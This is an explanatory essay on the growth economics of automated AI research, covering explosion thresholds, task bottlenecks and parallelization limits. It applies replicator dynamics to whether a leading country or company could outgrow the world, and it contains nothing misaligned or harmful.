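Machines don't have to do everything for growth to explode. Aghion and colleagues consider a Cobb–Douglas economy, in which 1% more machines always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce people have become. Let m be the share of production tasks that machines do, and let f be their share of research tasks. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. The extra output pays for more machines, which raise output again, until output and machines have both risen by 1/(1 − m)%. Each 1% increase in machines eventually improves technology by f/β%. Growth explodes if the original 1% comes back as more than 1%, so the condition is

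f/((1 − m)β) > 1.

If machines do half of both kinds of task and β is 1/2, the left-hand side is 2 and there is a singularity. With a β of 3.1, machines would have to do 76% of both. (The last step of the published proof was wrong, but Philip Trammell, an economist now at Epoch AI, found the error and supplied a correct proof.)

### Software, hardware and the money for more chips

The 76% figure is based on the assumption that all technology is equally hard to improve. In their 2026 model of several research sectors, Davidson and colleagues separate software and hardware from technology in the rest of the economy. Their values of β are roughly 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for everything else.

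The amount of work that AI can do, M, is the product of three things:

M = S × H × C.

S is again the quality of software, H is the computing power a dollar buys, and C is the money spent on chips. Better chips therefore speed up software research, and better software speeds up chip research. We can derive the condition for explosive growth by tracing the effects of a 1% increase in M through the economy.

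- AI does a share fS of the tasks in software research, so research input there rises by fS%. This eventually raises S by fS/βS%.
- AI does a share fH of the tasks in hardware research, which raises H by fH/βH%.
- AI does a share fY of the work that people would otherwise do in producing goods and services. This eventually raises output by fY%.
- AI does a share fA of the tasks in all other research. This improves general technology by fA/βA% and eventually raises output by fA/((1 − α)βA)%.

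In the last expression, 1 − α is labour's share of output and α is capital's share. The division by 1 − α is there because higher output pays for more buildings and machines, which raise output further. (The same multiplication occurs in production, where it cancels labour's share and leaves just fY.)

If people spend a constant share of output on chips, C rises in proportion to output. All four effects then add to M, and growth explodes if the extra 1% comes back as more than 1%:

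fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1.

The table shows how large a share of tasks AI would have to do if labour receives 60% of output.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four | f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | f × (1 + 5) | 17% |
| Hardware research only | f × 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | f × 1 | 100%, exactly on the boundary |

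These shares are low mostly because of hardware. With a βH of 0.2, each 1% increase in research input eventually improves chips by 5%. The 0.2 estimate comes from the history of chip density, and chips may become harder to improve as they approach physical limits. If βH were 0.4, the required share would rise from 13% to 20% across all four sectors, and from 20% to 40% for hardware research alone.

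The condition also doesn't show how fast growth would accelerate. If AI did 14% of the tasks everywhere, a 1% increase in AI work would lead to only a 1.06% further increase, and part of that would come years later, after companies had designed the chips and built the factories. Growth would be superexponential but would accelerate only gradually.

Davidson and colleagues' simulation produces a much faster explosion. With AI doing all of the software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The software loop alone contributes exactly 1 to the sum. The 5% shares in the other sectors raise the total to about 1.33, and three quarters of that increase comes from hardware.

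The six-year estimate depends on several assumptions besides full automation of software research. The simulation extrapolates recent trends in AI progress and assumes that the estimated values of β hold far beyond the range in which they were measured. A βS of 1 puts software exactly on the boundary, and published estimates fall on both sides of it. With a βS of 1.5, the sum would be 0.99 and there would be no singularity.

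### Tasks that AI can't do

The calculation of those thresholds assumes that a large amount of AI work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of human work on others. This may not be true of research. For example, a thousand brilliant drug designs don't replace a clinical trial.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, examines this problem using an average in which the least productive tasks count most. His main example is the harmonic mean. Two tasks that each have a productivity of 1 have a harmonic mean of 1, which rises only to 2 even if one task becomes infinitely productive.

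The next table assumes that a third of research spending currently goes on machines and other non-labour inputs, and that AI becomes infinitely good at the tasks it does.

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Speed of research compared with today |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines do now | 1.44 times |
| All tasks that machines do now | 2.25 times |
| Those, plus 25% of the human tasks | 4 times |
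| Those, plus 50% of the human tasks | 9 times |
| Those, plus 90% of the human tasks | 225 times |

The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. Jones's standard for "transformative" AI is a tenfold acceleration, which requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however intelligent it is.

Some evidence supports the harmonic mean. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found bottlenecks in all of them, with the typical field close to a harmonic mean. But they measured the effect of varying the people in a team, and AI may combine with people differently. Jones also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

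The same calculation is more favourable to an explosion in software. Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up progress enormously in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and much less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a general formula for the limit that human tasks impose. If L people work with unlimited computing power, their total research capacity can't exceed

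L/(1 − a)^(1/(1−σ)),

where a is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily work on one task makes up for a shortage in another. A σ of 1/2 corresponds to the harmonic mean. In that case, research capacity is at most 100 times L when AI can do 90% of the tasks and 10,000 times L when it can do 99%. With a σ of 0.3, the figures are about 27 and 720.

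This limit rises steeply as the last human tasks disappear, so the effect of bottlenecks depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. In one of Aghion and colleagues' models, machines take over a constant fraction of those tasks each year. If the fraction is 2% and σ is 1/2, this has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 4% a year, because a fixed number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With a β of 3.1, technology would keep growing at about 1.3% a year, without an explosion.

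For growth to accelerate, progress itself has to speed up automation. Suppose that βS is 0.7, λ is 1 and σ is 1/2. Each doubling of software quality makes further percentage improvements 1.6 times as hard, so research capacity must rise more than 1.6-fold per doubling. The limit rises that fast only if each doubling automates more than about 22% of the tasks that still need people. Davidson and colleagues likewise conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. That is a good answer to the claim that bottlenecks make an explosion impossible, but it doesn't show that AI will take over the last tasks, which may be the hardest, at the necessary pace.

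### How fast machines have taken over tasks so far

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to measure that pace in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, tasks are "weak links", meaning that every task is essential and the scarcest one limits output. Their σ is 0.3.

They first calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks and nothing else changed. For the tasks that software does now, about 2% of the American economy, output would rise by less than 1%. For all the cognitive work that people could do remotely, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20%. Even an intelligence explosion in software could therefore have a modest immediate effect on total output. But the second figure is sensitive to σ, and output would rise by 50% if σ were 1/2 and more than triple if σ were 3/4.

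Over time, growth depends mainly on how many tasks move from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

They then simulate the future in two ways. The first simulation continues the pattern of American business as a whole. Although automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before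 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The slow simulation is closer to an explosion than it looks. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of total feedback that must exceed 1 for growth to explode. It is about 2.06 in the computer case and 0.95 in the business case, where growth would eventually settle at 19% a year. Growth approaches that rate so slowly that the next 75 years look nearly the same whether machines eventually do 97% of the tasks or all of them.

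The historical measurement behind both simulations is rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If automation actually happened half as fast as estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary, and its numbers have changed between drafts.

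Critics mostly accept that weak links limit growth but dispute how long they will last. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026), written after a talk by Charles Jones, quotes growth of 13% in 2040 for the fastest modelled scenario. It predicts at least 30% instead, arguing that automation will happen earlier than that scenario assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

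Both calibrations draw on periods when each new machine took over a narrow set of tasks. If an AI system could learn most jobs, the past pace would be a poor guide. The computer case, however, already assumes very rapid progress in building, nursing and other physical work. That seems generous unless robots improve about as quickly as chips have.

### Computing for experiments

Even in software research, where people could become unnecessary, a shortage of computing power could hold back the feedback loop. Doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would not double the computing power available for their experiments.

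Tadepalli discusses a formula in which labour has an exponent of 0.55. Under that formula, an r measured for labour and computing together must then exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for growth to accelerate. If the two inputs complement each other more strongly than the formula assumes, growth eventually slows down whatever the value of r.

Better software relieves part of the shortage. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model also halves the compute needed for an experiment that consists of training one. If every doubling of S let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, both inputs would rise in proportion to S and the threshold for r would return to 1.

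This works only if AI researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a constant size. If they have to test new methods on models as large as the ones they plan to release, better efficiency lets them train a more capable model for the same money but doesn't give them more tests. Josephson found that the most valuable improvements at large scale also take the most computing to discover, which suggests that they may have to run such large tests. AI researchers might compensate by choosing their experiments more carefully, but nobody has measured how much computing better judgement can replace.

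The obvious remedy is to buy more chips, which adds hardware to the loop. β is much lower for hardware, making an explosion more likely, but the time needed for factories slows the loop down.

### How many researchers can work at once

A company with unlimited chips would still be constrained by steps that must happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

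In the idea production function, by contrast, enough researchers could double the factory's productivity in any length of time, however short, even with λ below 1. Trammell instead caps the research effort that people or AI systems can use at once. The cap rises as they develop better ways to divide up work and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents or a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory in parallel.

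Trammell distinguishes three cases. A simple version of the software loop illustrates them. In this version, βS is 0.7, λ is 1, and the ceiling already limits research at the start. Software quality initially grows at 100% a year, compounded continuously.

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. Growth accelerates, and S becomes infinite after 3.3 years.
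- If the ceiling rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than research gets harder, growth still accelerates. With a ceiling proportional to S^0.8, S becomes infinite after 10 years.
- If the ceiling rises only as fast as research gets harder, in proportion to S^0.7, growth continues at 100% a year without accelerating.

If the ceiling rose even more slowly, growth would slow down. The returns to research, r, are about 1.4 in every case, so an estimate of r above 1 isn't enough to predict an explosion, although an r below 1 still rules one out in this model.

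Adding researchers can't speed up some parts of research. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems should be better at this than people, because new copies can start with everything their predecessors knew and can share code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but not an unlimited number.

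AI could also speed up research without adding researchers. Trammell mentions that it could improve judgement about which ideas to pursue, and that AI systems presumably won't leave a laboratory to start a competitor. Companies might also make their systems' reasoning more varied. At present, copies of one model have the same biases, so a hundred of them are much less varied than a hundred people.

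Hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The group size at which additional agents stopped helping would show where the ceiling is, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly it rises.

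### How informed people judged the odds

Forethought's research note of March 2025 gives the most explicit odds on whether progress would accelerate once AI had taken over the work of improving AI. It describes its methods as rough.

| Feedback loops | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip design alone | about 65% |
| Software and chip design | about 75% |
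| Chip production alone, with robots doing the physical work | about 80% |
| All three | about 90% |

The combined odds are higher because the values of r add together, as in Davidson and colleagues' condition. These odds exclude regulation and any decision to slow down, so Forethought considers the overall chance of acceleration lower.

Whether AI will take over the research at all is a separate question, and confidence that it will grew during 2026. In January, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reported on an expert workshop on automating AI research. AI systems were by then increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, and some observers took this as a sign that full automation was coming. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark went further in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). He had reluctantly come to believe that AI would automate AI research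 from end to end, and wrote that the consequences would be nearly impossible to forecast.

Economists who expect powerful AI can still expect slow growth. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so the largest gains will come late. His argument is compatible with Clark's prediction, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy and involves few physical tasks.

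In July 2026, Trammell thought that automating research would probably still produce a technological explosion, but that the usual evidence for this was incomplete, especially for predicting when it would happen. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October added evidence of faster progress, but people still led most of the research there, so the evidence couldn't show how research would progress if AI did all of it.

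## How growth laws decide whether competitors coexist or one takes over

If AI research accelerates at one company, it may accelerate at its rivals too. Whether the leader's advantage then shrinks, lasts or grows depends on the growth law. Chemists and biologists worked out much of the mathematics for a simpler kind of competitor, molecules that copy themselves. Their equation is

dx/dt = k x^q,

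where x is the number of molecules of one type and k measures how quickly that type copies itself. The exponent q is the total feedback exponent, which earlier sections called p. A molecule with a higher k is fitter in the biologist's sense, but q determines how much that helps it.

### Molecules that stick to their copies

In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski reported a short DNA-like strand that copied itself without enzymes. The strand is a template on which building blocks line up and join to form a new strand. *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) explains that copying slows down because a template and its copy easily stick together, and neither can take part in further copying until they separate.

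This leads to a square root in the growth equation. Let A be the number of single strands and B the number of pairs. Two strands have to meet to form a pair, so pairs form at a rate proportional to A², and they come apart at a rate proportional to B. When these rates balance, B is proportional to A². If nearly all strands are in pairs, the total x is about 2B, which makes A proportional to √x. Only single strands make copies, so

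dx/dt = k √x, with the solution x = (√x0 + kt/2)²,

where x0 is the starting number. Chemists call this parabolic growth. After a long time the starting number hardly matters, and x is close to k²t²/4. The final shares of competing types are therefore proportional to k². If one type has a k of 1 and another has a k of 1.5, they end up with 31% and 69% of the total, and the slower type keeps its 31% indefinitely.

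The competitors still coexist as q approaches 1, but the slower type's final share shrinks because final shares are proportional to k^(1/(1−q)). When q is 0.9, they are proportional to the tenth power of k, and the slower type keeps less than 2%.

When q = 1, growth is exponential and the ratio of type 1 to type 2 changes by a factor of e^((k1−k2)t). The type with the highest k eventually makes up almost all of the population, however rare it was at the start.

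The best-known example with q equal to 2 is the hypercycle, which Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed in the 1970s as a stage in the origin of life. In a hypercycle, several types of molecule form a ring, and each helps the next one to copy itself. Copying then requires two molecules to meet, so doubling the numbers quadruples the rate at which new molecules appear. Piñero and Solé (2018), in *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators*, use a simplified version in which two molecules of one type together produce another. Its solution is

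x = x0/(1 − k x0 t),

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(k x0). The type with the largest product of k and starting number gets there first.

Suppose one type has a k of 1 and starts at 1, while a fitter type has a k of 1.5 and starts at 0.6. The products of k and starting size are 1 and 0.9, so under hyperbolic growth the less fit type becomes infinite at t = 1, when the fitter type has only reached 6. The table shows the fitter type's share of the total under each growth law.

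| Growth law | Start | t = 0.9 | t = 10 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabolic, q = 1/2 | 37.5% | 50% | 66% | 69% |
| Exponential, q = 1 | 37.5% | 48% | 99% | 100% |
| Hyperbolic, q = 2 | 37.5% | 24% | no value | 0% |

The evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry called the outcome of parabolic growth the survival of everybody, that of exponential growth the survival of the fittest and that of hyperbolic growth the survival of the common. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (2013) repeats these names.

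Survival of the common makes it very hard for a better type to replace an established one. Under hyperbolic growth, each type's growth rate per molecule is k times its own number. In a population of constant size, a newcomer with a k of 1.5 beats a resident with a k of 1 only if it starts with more than 40% of the molecules. Even a newcomer with a k of 10 needs more than 9%, but a new mutant starts as a single molecule. The review *Hypercycle* calls this "one-for-ever selection" and uses it to explain why living things share one genetic code.

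Mutants of its own members can still threaten an established hypercycle. *Spatial aspects of prebiotic replicator coexistence and community stability* describes two kinds of these parasites. A selfish mutant receives catalytic help but gives none, and a shortcut mutant helps a molecule further round the ring replicate, bypassing the members in between. Hyperbolic replicators also remain theoretical. Chemists have made many parabolic replicators, but Sakref and Rivoire (2023), in *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*, note that no experiment had yet produced molecules that grow faster than exponentially.

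### Competition for a shared resource

So far each type has grown independently of the others, but real competitors often use the same building blocks. Schuster points out in *Recycling and growth in early evolution and today* that parabolic, exponential and hyperbolic growth all quickly exhaust their supplies.

Sakref and Rivoire model a reactor with a steady inflow of building blocks and a steady outflow that removes everything at the same rate. An exponential type survives only if the concentration of building blocks stays above a fixed level, 1/k. A parabolic type has no such limit in their model, because its growth rate per molecule, proportional to k/√x, rises as its concentration x falls. It can therefore keep growing when building blocks are too scarce for its exponential rival.

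In one case of the model, the exponential type has a k of 1, the parabolic type has a k of 2, and building blocks flow in at a concentration of 3. On its own, the exponential type would settle at a concentration of 2. But the parabolic type uses up building blocks until their concentration falls to 0.75, below the 1 that the exponential type needs, so the exponential type dies out.

With a richer inflow, both types can survive. The inflow must exceed 1/k1 + (k2/k1)², which is 5 here, where k1 belongs to the exponential type. At an inflow of 10, the exponential type settles at 5 and the parabolic one at 4. At an inflow of 100, they settle at 95 and 4. A higher growth exponent is therefore a decisive advantage only when resources are plentiful. A follow-up paper, *Design principles, growth laws, and competition of minimal autocatalysts* (Sakref and Rivoire, 2024), shows that molecules with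 this kind of advantage over exponential ones can be equally simple.

However, the equation exaggerates how well parabolic types survive. It makes their per-capita growth rate approach infinity as their number approaches zero, so they can never die out. Real strands rarely pair up when they are scarce, so they grow exponentially at a limited rate. Sakref and Rivoire acknowledge this but point out that a parabolic type can still exclude an exponential one.

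*The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by modelling single strands and pairs separately. In this model, there are definite limits on how many parabolic types can coexist. If an exponential type is also present, it accounts for every increase in the total number of molecules, while the numbers of the parabolic types stay the same. The parabolic types become a small minority, which random fluctuations could then eliminate. An exponential type always does better than a parabolic type that copies itself and separates from its copies at the same rates.

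Decay can also restore selection among parabolic types. If only single strands decay, a strand can't decay while it is in a pair. Pairing then delays copying but doesn't change how many copies a strand makes in its lifetime, so the type that makes the most copies wins. If pairs decay too, an abundant type loses strands before they can copy themselves. Meszéna and Szathmáry show that a somewhat slower type can then survive, because it is rarer and spends less time in pairs.

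Strands of different types may also stick to each other. If they do so as easily as strands of the same type, the total number of molecules slows every type equally, and a rare type has no advantage. The total still grows parabolically, but the fittest type takes over. A growth law with q below 1 therefore lets the weaker competitor survive only if each type slows its own growth more than its rivals' growth.

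Spatial structure can produce selection in other ways. Molecules that grow parabolically can compete successfully when they spread over a surface. According to *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry*, when such molecules are enclosed in compartments, selection favours the compartments whose contents work best together, even if no molecule inside can eliminate another.

In small populations, chance also affects which competitors survive. Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024) simulated ten types of RNA-like molecule in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*. The next table shows the average share of types that survived.

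| Fastest type compared with slowest | 1,000 molecules | 10,000 molecules | 100,000 molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times as fast | 44% | 78% | 87% |
| 10 times as fast | 30% | 56% | 62% |
| 19 times as fast | 26% | 48% | 60% |

The survivors were not always the fastest copiers. Sequences with many of the strongly binding letters G and C stayed in pairs for longer and tended to die out. When Paczkó and colleagues gave all types the same proportion of these letters and prevented different types from pairing, all ten survived, even with 10,000 molecules and a tenfold difference in copying speed. Only one type survived in another version of the model, which had a very small supply of building blocks, large differences in copying speed, and pairs that decayed rapidly.

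### When the competitors are countries or companies

Tom Davidson applies the same mathematics to national economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. If AI made growth hyperbolic, the larger economy would grow faster and produce an ever larger share of world output.

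The table below shows how many times larger a leading economy is than a follower when both follow the same equation. The leader starts at x = 1 with a growth rate of 2% a year, and the follower starts at half that size.

| Growth law | Start | Year 25 | Year 40 | Year 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential, 0.02 x^(1/2) | 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Exponential, 0.02 x | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
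| Double-exponential, 0.02 x(1 + ln x) | 2 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Hyperbolic, 0.02 x² | 2 | 3 | 6 | 51 |

The follower in the last row nearly doubles in size over the 49 years. It reaches the leader's starting size in year 50 and always stays exactly 50 years behind. Its share of total output falls because the leader gains more and more in each 50-year period.

Davidson gives a similar example with more familiar growth rates. If the leader's economy is 50% larger and both economies grow at about 3% a year, the follower is 14 years behind. If both then accelerate along the same path until output doubles every two years, the 14-year lag amounts to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large and produces over 99% of their combined output.

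The leader also pulls away in the double-exponential row, so a singularity isn't necessary for one competitor to take over. But the shape of the growth curve isn't enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on where the acceleration comes from. In the table, each economy's growth rate rises with its own size. Kurzweil's resources model can produce the same curve with growth rates that depend on outside resources instead. If those resources grow equally fast for both competitors, a twofold lead stays twofold.

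For AI developers, the returns to research, r, have the same role as the exponent. Suppose that two companies have the same number of chips, keep their discoveries secret and follow the same path three months apart. As in the earlier example of the software loop, β is 0.5, AI does all the research and the leader's first doubling of software quality takes six months.

| r | Leader's software compared with follower's, at the start | After the leader's software has improved 1,024-fold |
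|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.44 times as good | 1.20 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| 1.4 | 1.37 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 1.31 times | 32 times |

With an r of 0.8, the lead shrinks even though AI is improving itself. With an r of 1.4, progress accelerates, but the leader is only about three times ahead after a thousandfold improvement. At that point, a follower with three times as many chips could run as many AI researchers as the leader. An r above 1 therefore makes a lead grow, but turning a three-month lead into a commanding one may take much stronger feedback.

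### Trade and dependence on other countries

The calculation for countries assumes that each economy grows in isolation, but countries trade, which is Davidson's first objection to his own argument. If they trade freely, each country's growth rate depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading and the other countries kept trading with each other, they would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it.

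A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could give the United States such a share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be above 70%. This comparison only weakly supports the 70% figure, because Britain started from 1% and took four centuries to reach 8%. But the United States and its allies already produce about half of world output.

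Even a bloc with a majority can take a long time to pull away. On the hyperbola in the table, a bloc that starts with 51% of output has to grow about 220-fold before it is ten times as large as the rest. Resource limits, new alliances or a war could easily intervene before then.

A bloc might also break up. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form a bloc in the first place. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop part of its country from breaking away. The point about governments seems more convincing, since alliances have often broken up once their common rival was weak.

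Going alone is also difficult because no country makes everything it needs. Chip production, for example, depends on specialised suppliers in many countries, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing the finest circuits. Davidson answers that a leader could accept a temporary loss. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get better terms of trade.

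This works only if the losses are similar on both sides. Suppose the leader has 60% of output, and the break cuts its output by two thirds but the others' by only one third. The leader's output falls from 60 to 20 and the others' from 40 to about 27, so the leader has lost its majority and the others now grow faster.

The recovery time also depends on when the break happens. On the same hyperbola, recovering from a threefold loss takes four times as long as the next doubling would have taken without the break. If that doubling would have taken a week, the recovery takes about a month, which the leader might well accept, but a 20-year doubling means an 80-year recovery.

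### How quickly followers can copy

Davidson considers technological diffusion the most serious objection, because followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing methods. In AI, China's DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American companies' training techniques. Davidson adds that even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph showing how performance improved with more computing, made similar models much easier to build.

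Even when knowledge diffuses from the leader to followers, a fixed delay leaves them further behind the faster the leader grows. Suppose followers always copy what the leader had two years ago. If the leader's technology improves by 3% a year, the followers are about 6% behind. If it doubles every year, they are a factor of four behind, and if it doubles every month, they are a factor of about 17 million behind. The relative gap stays constant only if the delay shrinks in proportion to the doubling time.

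In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one competitor could gain a decisive lead even if AI progress sped up gradually. He supposed that progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. Leaks and spying would speed up only slightly, because they would still depend on people and human institutions. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union did not build an atomic bomb until four years after the United States. Weapons had often become obsolete within 30 years during the industrial era, so Kokotajlo reasoned that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive at the faster pace.

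Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology secret and failed, as spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought a single AI company could keep secrets more easily than a whole economy, would need to keep them for much less time, and could survive for years on investors' money without selling its best technology.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the company's lead is three years. If public discoveries then raise the rival's pace to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 3,000 secret ideas.

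The review compares two competitors to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is the hyperbolic case from the table, where each competitor's acceleration comes from its own progress. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks a lot. Kokotajlo concluded that public progress makes it much harder to keep a lead, though a company that did 30% of the important research might still gain a decisive advantage.

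How much diffusion helps followers depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret discoveries and how fast followers can copy them. Followers with only human engineers might well copy at ordinary human speed. But followers with their own AI systems, or access to the leader's, could use them to reverse-engineer new products. This would speed up copying, though perhaps not as much as AI speeds up the leader's research. A follower whose AI is six months older could be far behind if AI improves quickly enough in that time.

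There are also economic reasons to expect technology to spread. AI can supply abundant thinking, but making things requires factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside any one country. In Davidson's example, competing American companies sell AI services to German manufacturers, and the AI systems tell German workers how to turn existing factories into robot factories. Germany then has robots that can build more robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales.

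Davidson therefore concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to block the spread of technology. This would most likely involve an alliance extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian rivals. In a paper on international security, OpenAI also treats the routes by which technology spreads as one of the main influences on how quickly an advantage erodes.

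A single company would have a harder task, because it would need factories and machines as well as AI. Forethought puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company acquired $1 trillion of this and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's, reaching $512 trillion. With a doubling time of one year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, the company would have only $1.7 trillion. Davidson later decided that the comparison should start after a period of rapid software progress, when AI might design machines that reproduce much faster. He still thinks a company is unlikely to overtake everyone else, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

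### How far the comparison with molecules holds

The main lesson from the molecules is that the outcome depends on whose size affects each competitor's growth. Parabolic types coexist because each one slows its own growth, and they lose this protection when all types stick to one another. Similarly, a large economy gets further ahead when its growth depends on its own size. If trade and copying make everyone's growth depend on the world's total knowledge, competitors can all accelerate and keep roughly the same shares. Real economies lie between these cases, and nobody has measured how much of the feedback would stay inside the leading country or company.

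But a country can adopt its rival's methods and raise its own k, whereas a strand with a low k keeps it until a mutation changes it. A follower that copies is therefore better off than a slower molecule. Such followers also differ from the parasites of a hypercycle, which can destroy the ring they depend on. Followers may reduce the leader's profits, but their discoveries can help the leader too.

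Losing also means something different for countries than for molecules. In a reactor, the outflow removes any type of molecule that copies itself too slowly. A country whose share of world output falls from 20% to 1% may still be richer than before, and it may be very hard to dominate if it has nuclear weapons. Companies are more like the molecules, since one that can't cover its costs goes out of business.

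The comparison becomes closer if countries compete for a fixed supply of something essential. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and Davidson suggests that a leader could use a temporary advantage to claim much of the rest. If it didn't, followers would catch up once the leader's technology approached its physical limits and stopped improving. But if the leader already controlled most of the solar system's energy and materials, followers with equally good technology would still have far less to use it on.
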